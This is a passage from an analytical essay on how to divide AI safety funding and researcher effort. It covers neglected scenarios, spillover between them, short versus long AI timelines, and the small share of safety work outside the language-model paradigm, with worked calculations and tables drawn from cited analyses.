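and equal growth leaves the last ratio unchanged. The same is true of every curve in the table above, provided that both scenarios follow the same one.

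The comparison changes only if funding for one scenario grows faster than funding for the other. If A's funding doubles and B's stays at $5 million, B's advantage rises from eightfold to sixteenfold. If B's funding doubles and A's stays the same, the advantage falls to fourfold. So growth in total AI safety funding is not by itself a reason to favour a neglected scenario, though it might be a reason to give to a different cause or save money for later.

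A growing budget can also change the best split if returns fall faster in one scenario than in the other. Suppose a funder halves her bar, the lowest marginal return she will accept. Total spending should then double in an area with logarithmic returns and quadruple in one with square-root returns. Most of a large increase should therefore go where returns fall more slowly.

Coefficient Giving recently had to deal with this in global health. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that the organization expects to have much more money in future, and has cut the score a grant must reach from about 2,000 to about 1,000. (A grant scores 1,000 if each dollar does as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year.) At the same time, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million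 to $1 billion.

Coefficient Giving chose GiveWell mainly to bring the two organisations' bars closer together. While the bars differ, Coefficient Giving could do more good with the same money by moving it to whichever organisation has the higher bar. It also thinks GiveWell's returns fall more slowly than its own, partly because GiveWell has more other donors and partly because of the projects GiveWell supports. The amount Coefficient Giving gives to GiveWell is therefore more sensitive to changes in the bar. The bars were still unequal after the increase, as Coefficient Giving's new bar was equivalent to roughly 4.5 in GiveWell's units and GiveWell's was 6.

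If AI scenario A has many adequate projects and scenario B has only a few excellent ones, the next $5 million might belong in B. Most of the next $500 million belongs in A, because B would run out of excellent projects to fund.

### Work that counts in both scenarios

The calculations so far leave out spillover. Forethought thinks direct work aimed at AI arriving early builds a research community that could turn to other problems if AI takes longer. It adds that some work for later arrival can't be delayed without some loss, so this spillover doesn't cover everything.

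Let σ be the spillover from A to B. The $95 million in A then counts as 95σ million in B, and B's effective total is 5 + 95σ. Spillover weakens the case for B in two ways, because B is less neglected than it looked and another million in A now also does some good in B. The value of another million becomes

- in B: 0.3 ÷ (5 + 95σ)
- in A: 0.7 ÷ 95 + σ × 0.3 ÷ (5 + 95σ)

B's advantage disappears when these are equal:

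0.3 × (1 − σ) ÷ (5 + 95σ) = 0.7 ÷ 95

28.5 − 28.5σ = 3.5 + 66.5σ

σ = 25 ÷ 95 ≈ 0.26

If 26% of the work on A, or $25 million, is also useful in B, then B's effective total rises to $30 million and a funder has no reason to prefer B.

| Spillover from A to B | Value of the next dollar in B, relative to A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1 |
| 5% | 3.5 |
| 10% | 2.2 |
| 20% | 1.3 |
| 26% | 1.0 |
| 40% | 0.7 |

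The first few percentage points of spillover matter most. Spillover of 10% adds $9.5 million to B's $5 million and cuts B's advantage from a factor of eight to about two. The best split of the new $50 million also changes, to about $22 million for A and $28 million for B. Anyone who argues for moving money to a neglected scenario therefore needs an estimate of spillover, and the difference between 0% and 10% is easy to miss.

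Spillover from B to A helps B. If the same share of work carries over in both directions, B keeps some advantage until that share reaches about 38%.

The spillover from past work can also differ from the spillover of the next grant. Suppose 26% of past work on A is useful in B, but the next project in A is so specialised that none of it would be. Another million is then worth about 1.4 times as much in B as in A. Early work in a field may well be more general than later work, so the average spillover may overstate what the next grant in A contributes to B.

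A more serious weakness is that the algebra treats spillover as a perfect substitute for direct work. If B contains an essential problem that nobody working on A will address, that problem stays neglected however high the average spillover is. A funder should ask both how much of the work on A is relevant to B and which of B's problems it would solve.

### Scenarios that should get nothing

Before funding a scenario where no work has been done, a funder should check whether even the best available project there exceeds the minimum return she requires. The formula for logarithmic shares seems to give every scenario some money, however unlikely, because a logarithmic curve overrates the first work in such a scenario.

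With a total budget of $150 million, the proportional share for a scenario with a 1% chance would be $1.5 million. That may be too little to set up a useful organisation. Work on the other scenarios may also cover this share already. If 1% of that work is useful in this scenario, the spillover is worth about $1.5 million.

Because of spillover, even a fairly likely scenario may warrant no direct spending. In the worked example, B should get no direct funding if more than 30% of the work on A also counts toward B, even if nobody has spent anything on B directly. This threshold equals B's probability as long as stakes and tractability are equal and spillover runs only from A to B.

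When returns rise before they fall, a small budget should go to a single project. Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2007) studied this case in *Resource Allocation When Projects Have Ranges of Increasing Returns*, with vaccination campaigns, inventions and advertising in mind. For each project, they identified the amount of funding that achieves the most per dollar. If the whole budget is smaller than that amount for every project, all of it should go to whichever project would do the most good with it, even if others are nearly as good.

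Equalizing marginal returns identifies the best allocation only where those returns are falling. Suppose a funder splits a small budget equally between two identical projects, both at an early stage where each added dollar achieves more than the last. Their marginal returns are equal, so the split seems to satisfy the rule. But moving a dollar from either project to the other would increase the total return, because the project that received it would gain more than the other lost.

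The best allocation can also change abruptly as the budget grows. In a numerical example with two identical projects, Bobtcheff and colleagues found that one project should get everything until the budget reaches 1 (in the model's units). Between 1 and about 1.2, both should get something but one should get more, and above that they should get equal amounts. As the budget grows from 1 to about 1.2, the first project's funding falls from 1 to about 0.6. A funder who decides to support a second scenario may therefore need to cut funding for the first one for a while, which is difficult when that money pays for staff.

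### Why neglect alone is not enough

Under logarithmic returns and without spillover, another million does more good in B than in A only if the ratio of B's weight to A's is larger than the ratio of existing work in B to existing work in A. With spending at 95/5, B's probability must be above 5%. If it were 3%, another million would be worth 0.006 in B and 0.010 in A, although A has nineteen times as much money. Low stakes or low tractability can cancel B's advantage from having less funding in the same way.

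Neglect is still a useful clue. Oehlsen estimates that philanthropists spend about 45 cents on lead exposure for each year of healthy life lost to it. That is roughly a hundredth of the figure for malaria or tuberculosis, and at most a thousandth of the figure for cancer. She thinks such a gap suggests that people may have overlooked some easy opportunities, but notes that it doesn't show whether progress is possible.

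The case for lead also relied on evidence of progress. Researchers and the government of Bangladesh reduced the share of turmeric samples contaminated with lead from 47% in 2019 to zero in 2021 by testing samples in markets, working with suppliers and fining sellers. Oehlsen says tractability is typically the hardest factor to assess in a new area, and many candidates fall into a vague middle range. For a neglected AI scenario, the equivalent evidence would be a specific project that capable people could start and that would plausibly help if the scenario occurred. This evidence is usually weaker than the evidence for lead because the AI systems may not exist yet.

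A scenario can be neglected because it is new, because work on it is technically difficult or risky, or because other funders investigated it and found nothing worth supporting. Asking those funders is useful because the scenario's low funding is a much better reason to invest if they never looked at it than if they looked and decided against it.

### Comparing marginal returns in practice

To apply the rule, a funder has to estimate the marginal returns of two areas on the same scale. This is difficult even in global health, where researchers can count deaths and measure incomes. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes several rounds of checks in which the two organisations assessed samples of each other's grants.

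Coefficient Giving and GiveWell agreed closely about GiveWell's grants. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's estimates for those grants were on average 1.11 times GiveWell's. The two disagreed much more about Coefficient Giving's grants, which include more speculative bets on policy and research. Coefficient Giving's estimates for these were 1.27 times GiveWell's in the 2022 sample and roughly three times GiveWell's in the 2025 sample. Coefficient Giving couldn't isolate the reasons for the increase because both the researchers and the grants had changed.

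Coefficient Giving gave equal weight to both sides' views and revised its estimate of how much of GiveWell's benefit comes from health. These changes made GiveWell's grants look 44% better and were the more important of the two reasons it now expected the two organisations' marginal returns to be about equal. GiveWell puts less weight on such comparisons because estimates for speculative work depend heavily on assumptions that are very hard to check.

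AI safety grants are more like the speculative policy and research grants than like malaria nets, so an error of at least a factor of three seems likely. A threefold error would not reverse B's eightfold advantage under logarithmic returns. It is large enough to reverse B's 1.9-fold advantage under square-root returns, and also the 2.2-fold advantage that remains under logarithmic returns when 10% of the work on A counts in B.

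## Short and long timelines: which gets more work before its deadline

A problem that must be solved by 2029 can benefit only from work done before then, while one that must be solved by 2046 gets another seventeen years of work, probably from a larger field. The earlier scenario can therefore look crowded today and still turn out to be the neglected one, because neglect depends on all the work people will have done by the deadline.

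### Headcount today and total work by the deadline

Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety, with 900 preparing for transformative AI in three years and 100 preparing for it in twenty. Both groups grow by 15% a year, within the 10 to 25% that Forethought gives for past growth of the effective altruism community.

By their deadlines, the early problem will have received about 3,100 researcher-years and the late problem about 10,200 from its own small group. But if AI hasn't arrived after three years, the larger group (by then nearly 1,400 people) will no longer have a reason to prepare for that date. If they all switch to the late problem, it will end up with about 99,000 researcher-years.

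Nine times as many people work on the early problem today as on the late one, but the late problem will have received about 32 times as much total work by its deadline. Under logarithmic returns, if the two dates were equally likely, one more researcher-year would therefore be worth about 32 times as much on the early problem. Growth in the field accounts for much of this gap, but even if the field stayed at 1,000 people, the late problem would end up with more than six times as much work.

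The same reasoning shows how the field should divide its effort now. Let E be all the work it can do before the early deadline, T all the work it can do before the late one, and p the probability of early arrival. Assume that AI arrives on one of the two dates, that returns are logarithmic, that the scenarios have equal stakes and tractability, and that no work counts in both. The early problem should then get a share p of the total T. All of that has to come out of E, so

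share of present effort for early arrival = p × T ÷ E, up to a maximum of 100%.

If the deadlines are ten and twenty years away and the field stays the same size, it will do twice as much total work by the later deadline as by the earlier one. A 30% chance of early arrival then justifies putting 60% of present effort into the early problem, and a 50% chance justifies putting in all of it. If the field grows by 15% a year, it will do about five times as much total work by the later deadline, and a 20% chance is enough to justify putting everyone on the early problem.

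That conclusion also assumes that work for late arrival can wait ten years without loss, and some of it can't. Forethought gives the examples of building an AI safety field in China and supporting candidates for junior political offices, who may later move into more powerful ones. If a project needs fifteen years of consecutive steps and AI arrives in twenty, somebody has to start it within five. A funder considering work for late arrival should therefore ask when it has to begin. She can leave it for now if it can start in 2035, but if it has to start in 2027, it has an early deadline even though it is meant for late arrival.

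Preparations for long timelines may also come to nothing. Cotton-Barratt points out that another catastrophe might happen first, or unforeseen events might ruin long-term plans. If the chance of this is 2% each year, a project that pays off in twenty years loses about a third of its expected value.

### Two models from 2015

In 2015 Cotton-Barratt tried to quantify this comparison. He defined "soon" as roughly human-level artificial general intelligence arriving within 20 years, and "later" as it arriving in 20 to 70 years. He built two models that err in opposite directions.

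The direct model assumes that extra work today has no effect on how much work other people do. Under logarithmic returns, the value of early work divided by the value of late work is then the product of three ratios:

If returns to work are logarithmic, the value of a little more work on the early scenario, relative to the same amount on the late one, is (probability of early ÷ probability of late) × (relevance of early work ÷ relevance of late work) × (total work on late ÷ total work on early).

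Relevance is how useful a unit of work done now is compared with one done shortly before AI arrives. It tends to be lower if AI arrives late, because people today know less about what those systems will look like.

The growth model assumes that work attracts more work. If someone increases the total work ever done on a problem by 1%, the total stays 1% higher than it would have been right up to the deadline. This leaves only two ratios:

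(probability of early ÷ probability of late) × (past work on late ÷ past work on early).

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of all four ratios from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, early to late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, late to early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
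| Past work, late to early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the median values, the direct model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so early work is about three times as valuable as late work. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so late work is about one and a half times as valuable as early work.

To see why they disagree, suppose the early problem has received 100 researcher-years and will have 1,000 by its deadline, while the late problem has received 300 and will have 10,000. In the direct model, one more researcher-year adds 0.1% to the early total or 0.01% to the late one, a tenfold difference. In the growth model, it adds 1% to the existing work on the early problem or 0.33% to that on the late one, and these percentages persist. By the deadlines, they amount to 10 extra researcher-years on the early problem and 33 on the late one. Early work's percentage advantage therefore shrinks from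 tenfold to threefold, which is too little to make up for the early scenario's lower probability.

Which model fits better depends on the work. A paper that answers a narrow technical question contributes roughly its own results and no more, as in the direct model, while a course whose graduates go on to train others is closer to the growth model. Cotton-Barratt concluded that work on scenarios where AI arrives late is useful mainly for the attention and further work it attracts, and that people should design it with that in mind. He also thought the growth model probably overstates the value of such work, because it assumes that the number of people working on each problem keeps growing exponentially until the deadline.

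The estimates are very weak evidence for either result. They came from one institute, three of the four ratios had only five estimates each, and the eight probability estimates were not independent because they followed a group discussion. Changing only the estimate of total work, from the lowest answer to the highest, moves the direct model's result from 0.46 to 9.9. Cotton-Barratt accepted that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the recommendation. He was confident only that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and he saw a weak case for more work on early arrival.

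He counted any arrival up to 2035 as "soon", so his factor of 3.3 has no bearing on the current debate over 2027 versus 2035. That factor also reflects the forecasts of the time. A probability ratio of 0.22 means an 18% chance of early arrival, given arrival within 70 years. With a ratio of 3 for past work, the growth model favours early work once that chance exceeds 25%, and many forecasters would now put it higher.

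But the amount of past work has also changed since 2015. If the early problem has now received three times as much work as the late one, instead of a third as much, the growth model favours early work only when the chance of early arrival is above 75%.

As a check on the models, Cotton-Barratt asked whether people would naturally work too much or too little on early arrival. People like problems that are close and concrete, which would draw them to early scenarios. They also hate to look silly, and someone who spends twenty years on a possibility with a 1% chance will probably look silly at the end. In 2015 he thought the fear of looking silly was the stronger effect. It is probably weaker now that well-known forecasters name dates within a few years. His related warning still applies. If preparation for an early date such as 2027 becomes very prominent and AI doesn't arrive by then, the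 public may pay less attention to safety when it does arrive, which would hurt the efforts of people preparing for a later date such as 2045.

### When nobody knows how large the field will be

A late deadline gives the field time to grow, but the field might not grow. Because its size by then is uncertain, the funder should average 1 divided by each possible size, rather than averaging the sizes themselves.

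Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is a 50% chance that the world starts to take AI risk seriously and the field becomes 10,000 times larger, and a 50% chance that the field stays the same size. In the first case, one more researcher contributes almost nothing. In the second, she contributes as much as she would today. On average, her work is worth about half as much as it would be with no chance of growth. Nearly all the value of work for late arrival comes from futures in which few other people join the field. A funder who based her estimate on the average field size (about 5,000 times today's) would conclude that the work was worth only 1/5,000 as much as with no growth, which is too low by a factor of 2,500.

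The same point can reverse the result of the direct model. Suppose the late problem is equally likely to receive the same total work as the early one or 19 times as much. The average is ten times as much, which matches the median estimate. But the average of 1 and 1/19 is about 0.53, so the late problem counts as only 1.9 times as crowded. The model then gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 1.9 = 0.63, which favors late work. Cotton-Barratt says the ratio is best understood as an average of this kind, but some of the five people who gave estimates may have pictured a single typical size.

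Even if the field doesn't grow, more work gets done before a late arrival than before an early one. A field of constant size does four times as much work in 60 years as in 15. If huge growth and no growth are equally likely, work for arrival in 60 years is worth about an eighth as much as work for arrival in 15, before the funder considers which date is more likely.

All of this assumes that early work is still useful when the deadline comes. Perhaps only work in the last ten years before the deadline counts, because only then can researchers see what the dangerous systems look like. In that case, if the field doesn't grow, both problems would receive the same amount of useful work, and the late one would be just as neglected as the early one. But a researcher today could help with the late problem only indirectly, for example by training people or by keeping an organisation alive until it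 is needed. A funder who defends work for late arrival because the field may stay small therefore also has to explain why work in 2026 would still matter decades later.

### Money and researchers on a short timeline

These comparisons measure resources in researcher-years, or assume that a dollar buys the same amount of work in every scenario. Forethought doubts that it does. It considers three possible dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It suggests that, to reduce the risk of AI taking control from humans, experienced people who can start at once should concentrate on the earlier dates, and funders on dates nearer 2035.

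Money and skilled people are scarce at different times. If AI research is automated by the end of 2027, the AI safety community will be fairly rich, because many of its members have invested in AI companies, but it will probably run out of time to spend most of that wealth well. Training researchers and building organisations takes time, so Forethought finds it hard to see how projects could usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars. With a 2035 deadline, funders could increase their spending gradually. They might also be able to pay for human-level AI researchers, which they could copy instead of recruiting.

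The same scenario can therefore be neglected for researchers but crowded for funders. Suppose the two scenarios are equally likely, and the 2027 problem will have received a fifth as many researcher-years as the 2035 problem. Another researcher-year is then worth five times as much in the 2027 scenario. Suppose also that $1 million pays for five researcher-years in the 2035 scenario but only one in the 2027 scenario, where it mostly raises the salaries of people already working on the problem. A dollar then does the same amount of good in both. A researcher should prefer the 2027 scenario and a funder should be indifferent, even if they agree about everything else.

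Forethought's argument is much stronger against planning to spend a very large fortune by 2027 than against making one more grant. Few funders have tens of billions of dollars. A donor with $1 million needs only one good team that could hire someone next month, and the argument gives her little reason to think that no such team exists. The argument is also weaker for things that money can buy quickly, such as computing power for an existing research group.

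Forethought partly acknowledges another difficulty with its argument for 2035. A later date gives the AI safety community more time to expand its money, people and knowledge, but it also gives governments and other institutions more time to do the same. Under logarithmic returns, the value of a contribution depends on the percentage it adds to the total. If the community doubles its own resources while the total grows tenfold, its percentage contribution falls to a fifth of what it was. A longer wait increases the community's leverage only if its resources grow faster than everyone else's, or if it learns to spend them much better.

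Some work aims to improve the future if AI does not take over, such as preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. For this work, Forethought tentatively favours scenarios in which advanced AI is at least ten years away, because the work is valuable only if humans keep control, and Forethought thinks that is more likely if advanced AI arrives later. If the chance of humans keeping control were 60% with arrival in 2027 and 80% with arrival in 2045, the same improvement would be worth a third more in the 2045 scenario.

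But the same improvement may be harder to achieve by then. Many people in AI safety now work at or with the leading AI companies, and they would probably find it harder to influence a government project or one in China. If their influence halved by 2045, the gain from better odds of survival would disappear. Forethought is unsure whether the achievable improvement is larger or smaller on long timelines.

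### How much depends on the leverage multipliers

In the Multiplier example from tlevin's *Timelines to what?*, the years before 2029 start with a 15% share of all important decisions about AI, and weighting the four periods by 3, 1, 1 and 1/3 raises that share to 44%. The post gives the years before 2029 more weight because they have fewer helpers and easier targets, and because existing efforts will have had longer to pay off in the later periods.

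The starting shares place more of the important decisions in later years than a forecast of capabilities alone would suggest. tlevin attributes to Greenblatt roughly a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automatic by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. Only 15% of the important decisions fall before 2029, because people will make many of them after that milestone, including decisions about how to use the new systems. A funder who treats the date of full automation as a deadline for all useful work will therefore put too much weight on the earliest years.

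The multipliers rest on one loosely related survey by Coefficient Giving, but they could be very wrong without changing the choice between starting work at once and taking a master's degree. The degree scores 63, and starting at once scores 45 plus 15 times the early multiplier. Starting at once therefore scores higher if the early multiplier is above 1.2, far below the 3 used in the example.

Other choices are much more sensitive to the multipliers. One example is the choice between a project that helps only before 2029 and an equally good one that helps only after 2036. Without multipliers, the later project is worth 2.7 times as much (40 against 15). With them, the earlier project is worth 3.4 times as much (45 against 13). The two projects are worth the same when early leverage is 2.7 times late leverage. The post's estimate of that ratio is nine, but a mistake in both multipliers could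 plausibly reverse the decision.

Under logarithmic returns, the best division of the field's resources depends on probability, stakes and tractability. Neglectedness shows how far the field is from that division. The 44% already includes neglectedness, because part of each multiplier exists because other people will have done less work on early arrival. Using the 44% as the share of resources the field should devote to arrival before 2029 would also be a mistake, since it would count neglectedness twice.

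Suppose the factor of 3 combines 2 for neglectedness with 1.5 for tractability, and the factor of 1/3 combines 1/2 for neglectedness with 2/3 for tractability. The target then uses only the tractability factors, and the four periods should get about 24%, 27%, 21% and 28%. These are shares of all the work done by each deadline. Early arrival should still get more than 24% of present effort, because later periods will receive most of their work later. The 44% is useful for scoring a plan that has effects in several periods.

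tlevin separates flexible investments from research that assumes late arrival. A master's degree loses some value because the field will be more crowded, but it is still useful if AI takes longer. Research for late arrival has the further problem of guessing at a situation that may look very different from the present. The best reply concerns the tractability of early arrival. Knowing which companies and politicians will matter in 2028 helps someone who can reach them by then, and a student with no contacts may have more influence on decisions in 2035, even if they are harder to foresee. For such a person, the early multiplier could easily be below 1.

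### Arguments that depend on the level of risk

Delaney lists considerations on both sides and finds those for focusing on short timelines a bit stronger. He suggests that people should perhaps focus on their 30th-percentile timeline, the date by which they think advanced AI has a 30% chance of arriving.

This rule doesn't resolve most of the disagreement about dates. For Metaculus users, who in February gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, the 30th percentile is around 2030. For the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, it would be in the early 2040s, assuming AGI arrives by 2100. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and says people should in theory weigh what their actions would achieve at every date.

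Two of his considerations favor different timelines, depending on how dangerous someone thinks AI is. If catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger probably comes from AI arriving unusually early, when the world is least prepared, so someone who wants to prevent catastrophe should focus on early scenarios. If catastrophe is very likely overall, early scenarios may be close to hopeless, and most of the achievable good comes from working on later ones.

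An S-shaped *logistic* curve combines both arguments in one formula. On this curve, each unit of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same amount, so the gain from a little more effort is proportional to s × (1 − s), where s is the chance of success without it. The gain is largest when s is 50% and falls towards zero as s approaches 0% or 100%.

| | Chance of success, early | Chance of success, late | Scenario where effort gains more |
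|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 40% | 95% | Early, by a factor of 5 |
| Pessimist | 2% | 40% | Late, by a factor of 12 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how two people who agree about timelines and neglectedness could sensibly choose different scenarios. They also illustrate why danger alone is a poor reason to focus on early arrival, since work helps only if the outcome can still be changed. A funder can't directly check which row describes her situation, and estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ at least as widely as estimates of the arrival date.

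Delaney also thinks early work keeps more options open. If AI turns out to be far off, people who prepared for early arrival have time to change their plans, whereas people who prepared for late arrival may have no time to do anything if it comes early. This argument is good for people whose skills transfer but, as he notes, fails for work such as community building, which takes many years and can't be rushed.

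In favor of focusing on longer timelines, he mentions that many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence later. A 25-year-old policy researcher may be advising a minister by 2036. The reply is that more senior people from outside the field will probably also be working on AI by then, so the people around her will have more influence too.

Politics could also favour waiting, because policy work may achieve more under a later US administration if the current one is unlikely to accept advice on AI regulation. But Delaney also lists the greater unpredictability of politics as a reason to prefer short timelines. Nobody knows whether the next administration will be more receptive, and anyone who starts drafting proposals only after it takes office will be late.

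One reader of the list asked for a table with specific kinds of work in the rows and arrival dates in the columns, because people given only general considerations have to work out for themselves what to do. Neither Delaney nor Forethought gives a complete table, but some of their judgements fit into one.

| Kind of work | When it looks most useful | Judgement from |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and governance inside AI companies | Can help even with very early arrival | Delaney |
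| US government policy | Almost any arrival date | Delaney |
| Domestic policy in China and in middle powers | Medium or late arrival | Delaney |
| Growing the AI safety community | Medium or late arrival | Delaney |
| Building an AI safety field in China | Late arrival | Forethought |
| Supporting candidates for junior political office | 2035 or 2045 | Forethought |

US government policy stands out because a funder can support it without betting on a particular timeline. That makes it a safe choice, but not necessarily the best one, because other funders can see the same advantage. Work that looks good on every timeline is likely to attract funders who expect short timelines as well as those who expect long ones.

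### Research that AI systems might finish

The choice between timelines would be less stark if research for late arrival also helped with early arrival. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) argues that a research programme that needs twenty years can still be useful if AI arrives in three, because researchers with AI assistance, or AI systems working on their own, could take it over wherever it stands. On this view, even a hopelessly incomplete programme has some value, because it gives future AI systems a developed direction that they might otherwise neglect.

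If Nesov is right, work aimed at late arrival also helps if AI arrives early, and it matters less that the work is speculative. A funder could then support long projects without betting against early arrival. She would want them to produce clear problem statements and written records of what failed, so that somebody else could continue. A project would be much harder to hand over if its progress existed mainly in the researchers' heads.

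The argument requires a period when AI systems are good enough to do the research and people can still trust and direct them. Forethought expects this period to be short if AI research is fully automated by 2027, because progress after that would probably be very fast. It expects a longer period if full automation comes later. If so, the handover would work worst in the early scenarios it is meant to help with, and best in the scenarios where human researchers also have the most time.

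AI systems that can do research would also affect the total amount of work done. If they can do a thousand researcher-years of useful safety work in the final months, a human researcher-year today adds very little to the total. It might still have a large effect if it determines which problems the AI systems work on. The prospect of AI labour therefore makes routine work less valuable now, and makes it more valuable to work out which questions are worth asking. This applies on any timeline, but more strongly where people expect a long period of usable AI labour.

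David Manheim, in a comment on Nesov's post, adds that an early form of AGI could arrive soon and superintelligence much later, and that making the first safe wouldn't necessarily make the second safe. The field would then face both the early and the late problems. The formula for present effort allows for only one arrival date, so it would give late work too small a share.

### Nobody has counted the field's effort by timeline

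All of these arguments depend on how much work each timeline receives, and there seems to be no published measurement of this. The ratios in the 2015 models were personal estimates, and neither tlevin nor Delaney offers a count. People in the field disagree even about which timeline gets more work. Some think the field already focuses heavily on early arrival, while others think most of its research would become useful only after many years.

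One way to compare the work done for short and long timelines is to sample grants and ask how much of each one's value would remain if transformative AI arrived in 2028, 2035 or 2045. This would be more informative than counting people by the date they expect, because someone who expects AI in 2045 may be developing tests that would be useful in 2028, and someone who expects it in 2028 may be running a fellowship whose graduates will do their best work in the 2030s. Reviewers would disagree about individual grants, but even rough answers would help to show whether past work favours the late problem by three to one, as the median estimate had it in 2015, or now favours the early one. In the growth model, the chance of early arrival needed to justify prioritising the early problem is 25% in the first case and 75% in the second.

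## Work centred on language models and the scenarios it leaves out

Nobody has counted AI safety work by timeline, but a funder can use rough counts by research topic to estimate which kinds of AI system the field is preparing for. *LLM-centred work* is safety work that assumes the dangerous systems will be large language models (LLMs) or their direct descendants. Dangerous systems could instead come from a different *paradigm*, a kind of AI that learns in a substantially different way.

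### Where the researchers are

A September 2025 headcount found the equivalent of about 620 people working full time in technical AI safety. Only one worked on *brain-like AGI safety*, which prepares for AI that learns and forms motives in roughly the way a human brain does. Eight worked on *agent foundations*, the mathematical and philosophical study of agents, goals and decisions, which should produce results that apply to any kind of system. The two fields made up about 1.5% of the total. Another ten people had worked on agent foundations at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but the 2025 headcount listed the institute only among advocacy groups.

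Not all of the other 98.5% worked on language models. Only 82 people had the label "LLM safety", and about a third of the field was in a miscellaneous category. If everyone in reinforcement learning safety and two small theoretical categories is also counted as working outside the LLM paradigm, the share outside it rises from 1.5% to about 7%.

Steven Byrnes is the one person working on brain-like AGI safety. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to *artificial superintelligence*, AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in nearly every domain. He says that many of them would agree AI algorithms might change a lot before then, but that they answer every other question about the future as if no such change were coming.

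Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates how many people work on each of roughly 70 research agendas.

| Agenda | What the researchers do | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Train models towards better outputs | More than 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a trained model | 100–200 |
| Capability evaluations | Test what models can do | 100+ |
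| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their failures | 100+ |
| Safeguards | Build filters and monitors around a model | 100+ |
| Reinforcement learning safety | Stop flawed rewards from producing harmful behaviour | 20–70 |
| Natural abstractions | Develop a theory of how systems learn concepts | 1–10 |
| Tiling agents | Study how a system could modify itself and keep its goals | 1–10 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | Study the brain's social instincts as a model for AI motives | 1–5 |
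| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents that covers humans and AI | 3 |

The upper estimates for the last four agendas total 28 people, about 3% of the 900 or more in the first five. Arb gives no figure for agent foundations.

Both sets of numbers are rough. The person who compiled the headcount found organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI replied that the centre had about 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that many Chinese groups were missing. The table also lists Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. Arb Research spent about two hours on each agenda, used only public information and placed some people in several categories. Its largest figure covers the teams that refine models at most AI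 companies, and much of what they do is probably ordinary product work.

These errors probably make other paradigms look less neglected than they are, because the people most likely to be missing from the count are those who train and test LLMs at companies and universities without calling it AI safety. There seems to be no comparable headcount for 2026. Arb thinks the field grows by around 20% a year, so the totals are probably higher now, but the split would have to have changed a great deal for 95/5 to overstate the imbalance.

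### How likely another paradigm has to be

Suppose transformative AI will come either from LLMs or from another paradigm, and the field puts 95% of its work into the LLM scenario and 5% into the other. Suppose also that the two scenarios have equal stakes and tractability, that returns are logarithmic, and that no work counts in both. Then, as in the earlier example with the same split, one more researcher does more good working on the other paradigm if its probability is above 5%. On these assumptions, anyone who gives it a 10% chance should want some researchers to move to it from LLMs.

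Spillover raises that threshold quickly. If 20% of the work on A is also useful in B, then B has effectively received 24 units of work (5 + 0.2 × 95) instead of 5, and the threshold rises to 24%. In general,

threshold = 5% + 95% × spillover,

which is the share of all the field's work that is useful in B. Moving a researcher pays only for someone who thinks B is more likely than that.

When spillover is this large, the exact number of people working directly on B matters little. If they make up only 1.5% of the field, a 20% spillover puts the threshold at 21% instead of 24%. A funder would therefore learn more by estimating spillover better than by counting those people more accurately.

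Low tractability also raises the threshold. The table shows how likely B has to be if the same percentage increase in work achieves as much there as in A, a third as much or a tenth as much.

| Spillover from A to B | Equal tractability | One third | One tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 14% | 34% |
| 10% | 15% | 34% | 63% |
| 20% | 24% | 49% | 76% |
| 40% | 43% | 69% | 88% |

Under square-root returns, a 20% spillover would raise the equal-tractability threshold from 19% to about 39%.

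Byrnes has said that many alignment researchers do not expect humans to invent a non-LLM route to AGI, but still give it more than a 10% chance. A researcher who gives it 15% should favour moving people if spillover is zero, but oppose moving them if spillover is 20%. Someone who gives B 30% and accepts the 20% spillover should want about an eighth of the field, or nearly 80 of the 620 researchers, to work on it directly.

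"Another paradigm" could also mean many different systems. If someone gives B 20% and assigns half of that to brain-like AI, work that helps only with brain-like AI should be weighted at 10%. That is still a high probability for an agenda that only one to five people work on. But the logarithmic curve is unreliable with so few people, and the agenda may be too small to make good use of one more researcher.

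### The case for a different paradigm

Byrnes bases his case mainly on the human brain. He thinks the cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units, is more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the human genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people used the same brain to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered and that LLMs lack. In his view, AI companies are making up for this with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

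His test for AGI is whether an AI can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. Humans can do this without anyone redesigning their brains. He expects the new kind of AI to be equally general, so that it could, for example, learn to operate an unfamiliar robot in a few hours, as a person can.

If he is right, the change could be extremely sudden. He guesses that training a human-level system from scratch would take about one gaming graphics card and a thousandth of the computing power companies used to train LLMs in 2022. He also guesses that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027* forecasts millions of person-years for the same gap.

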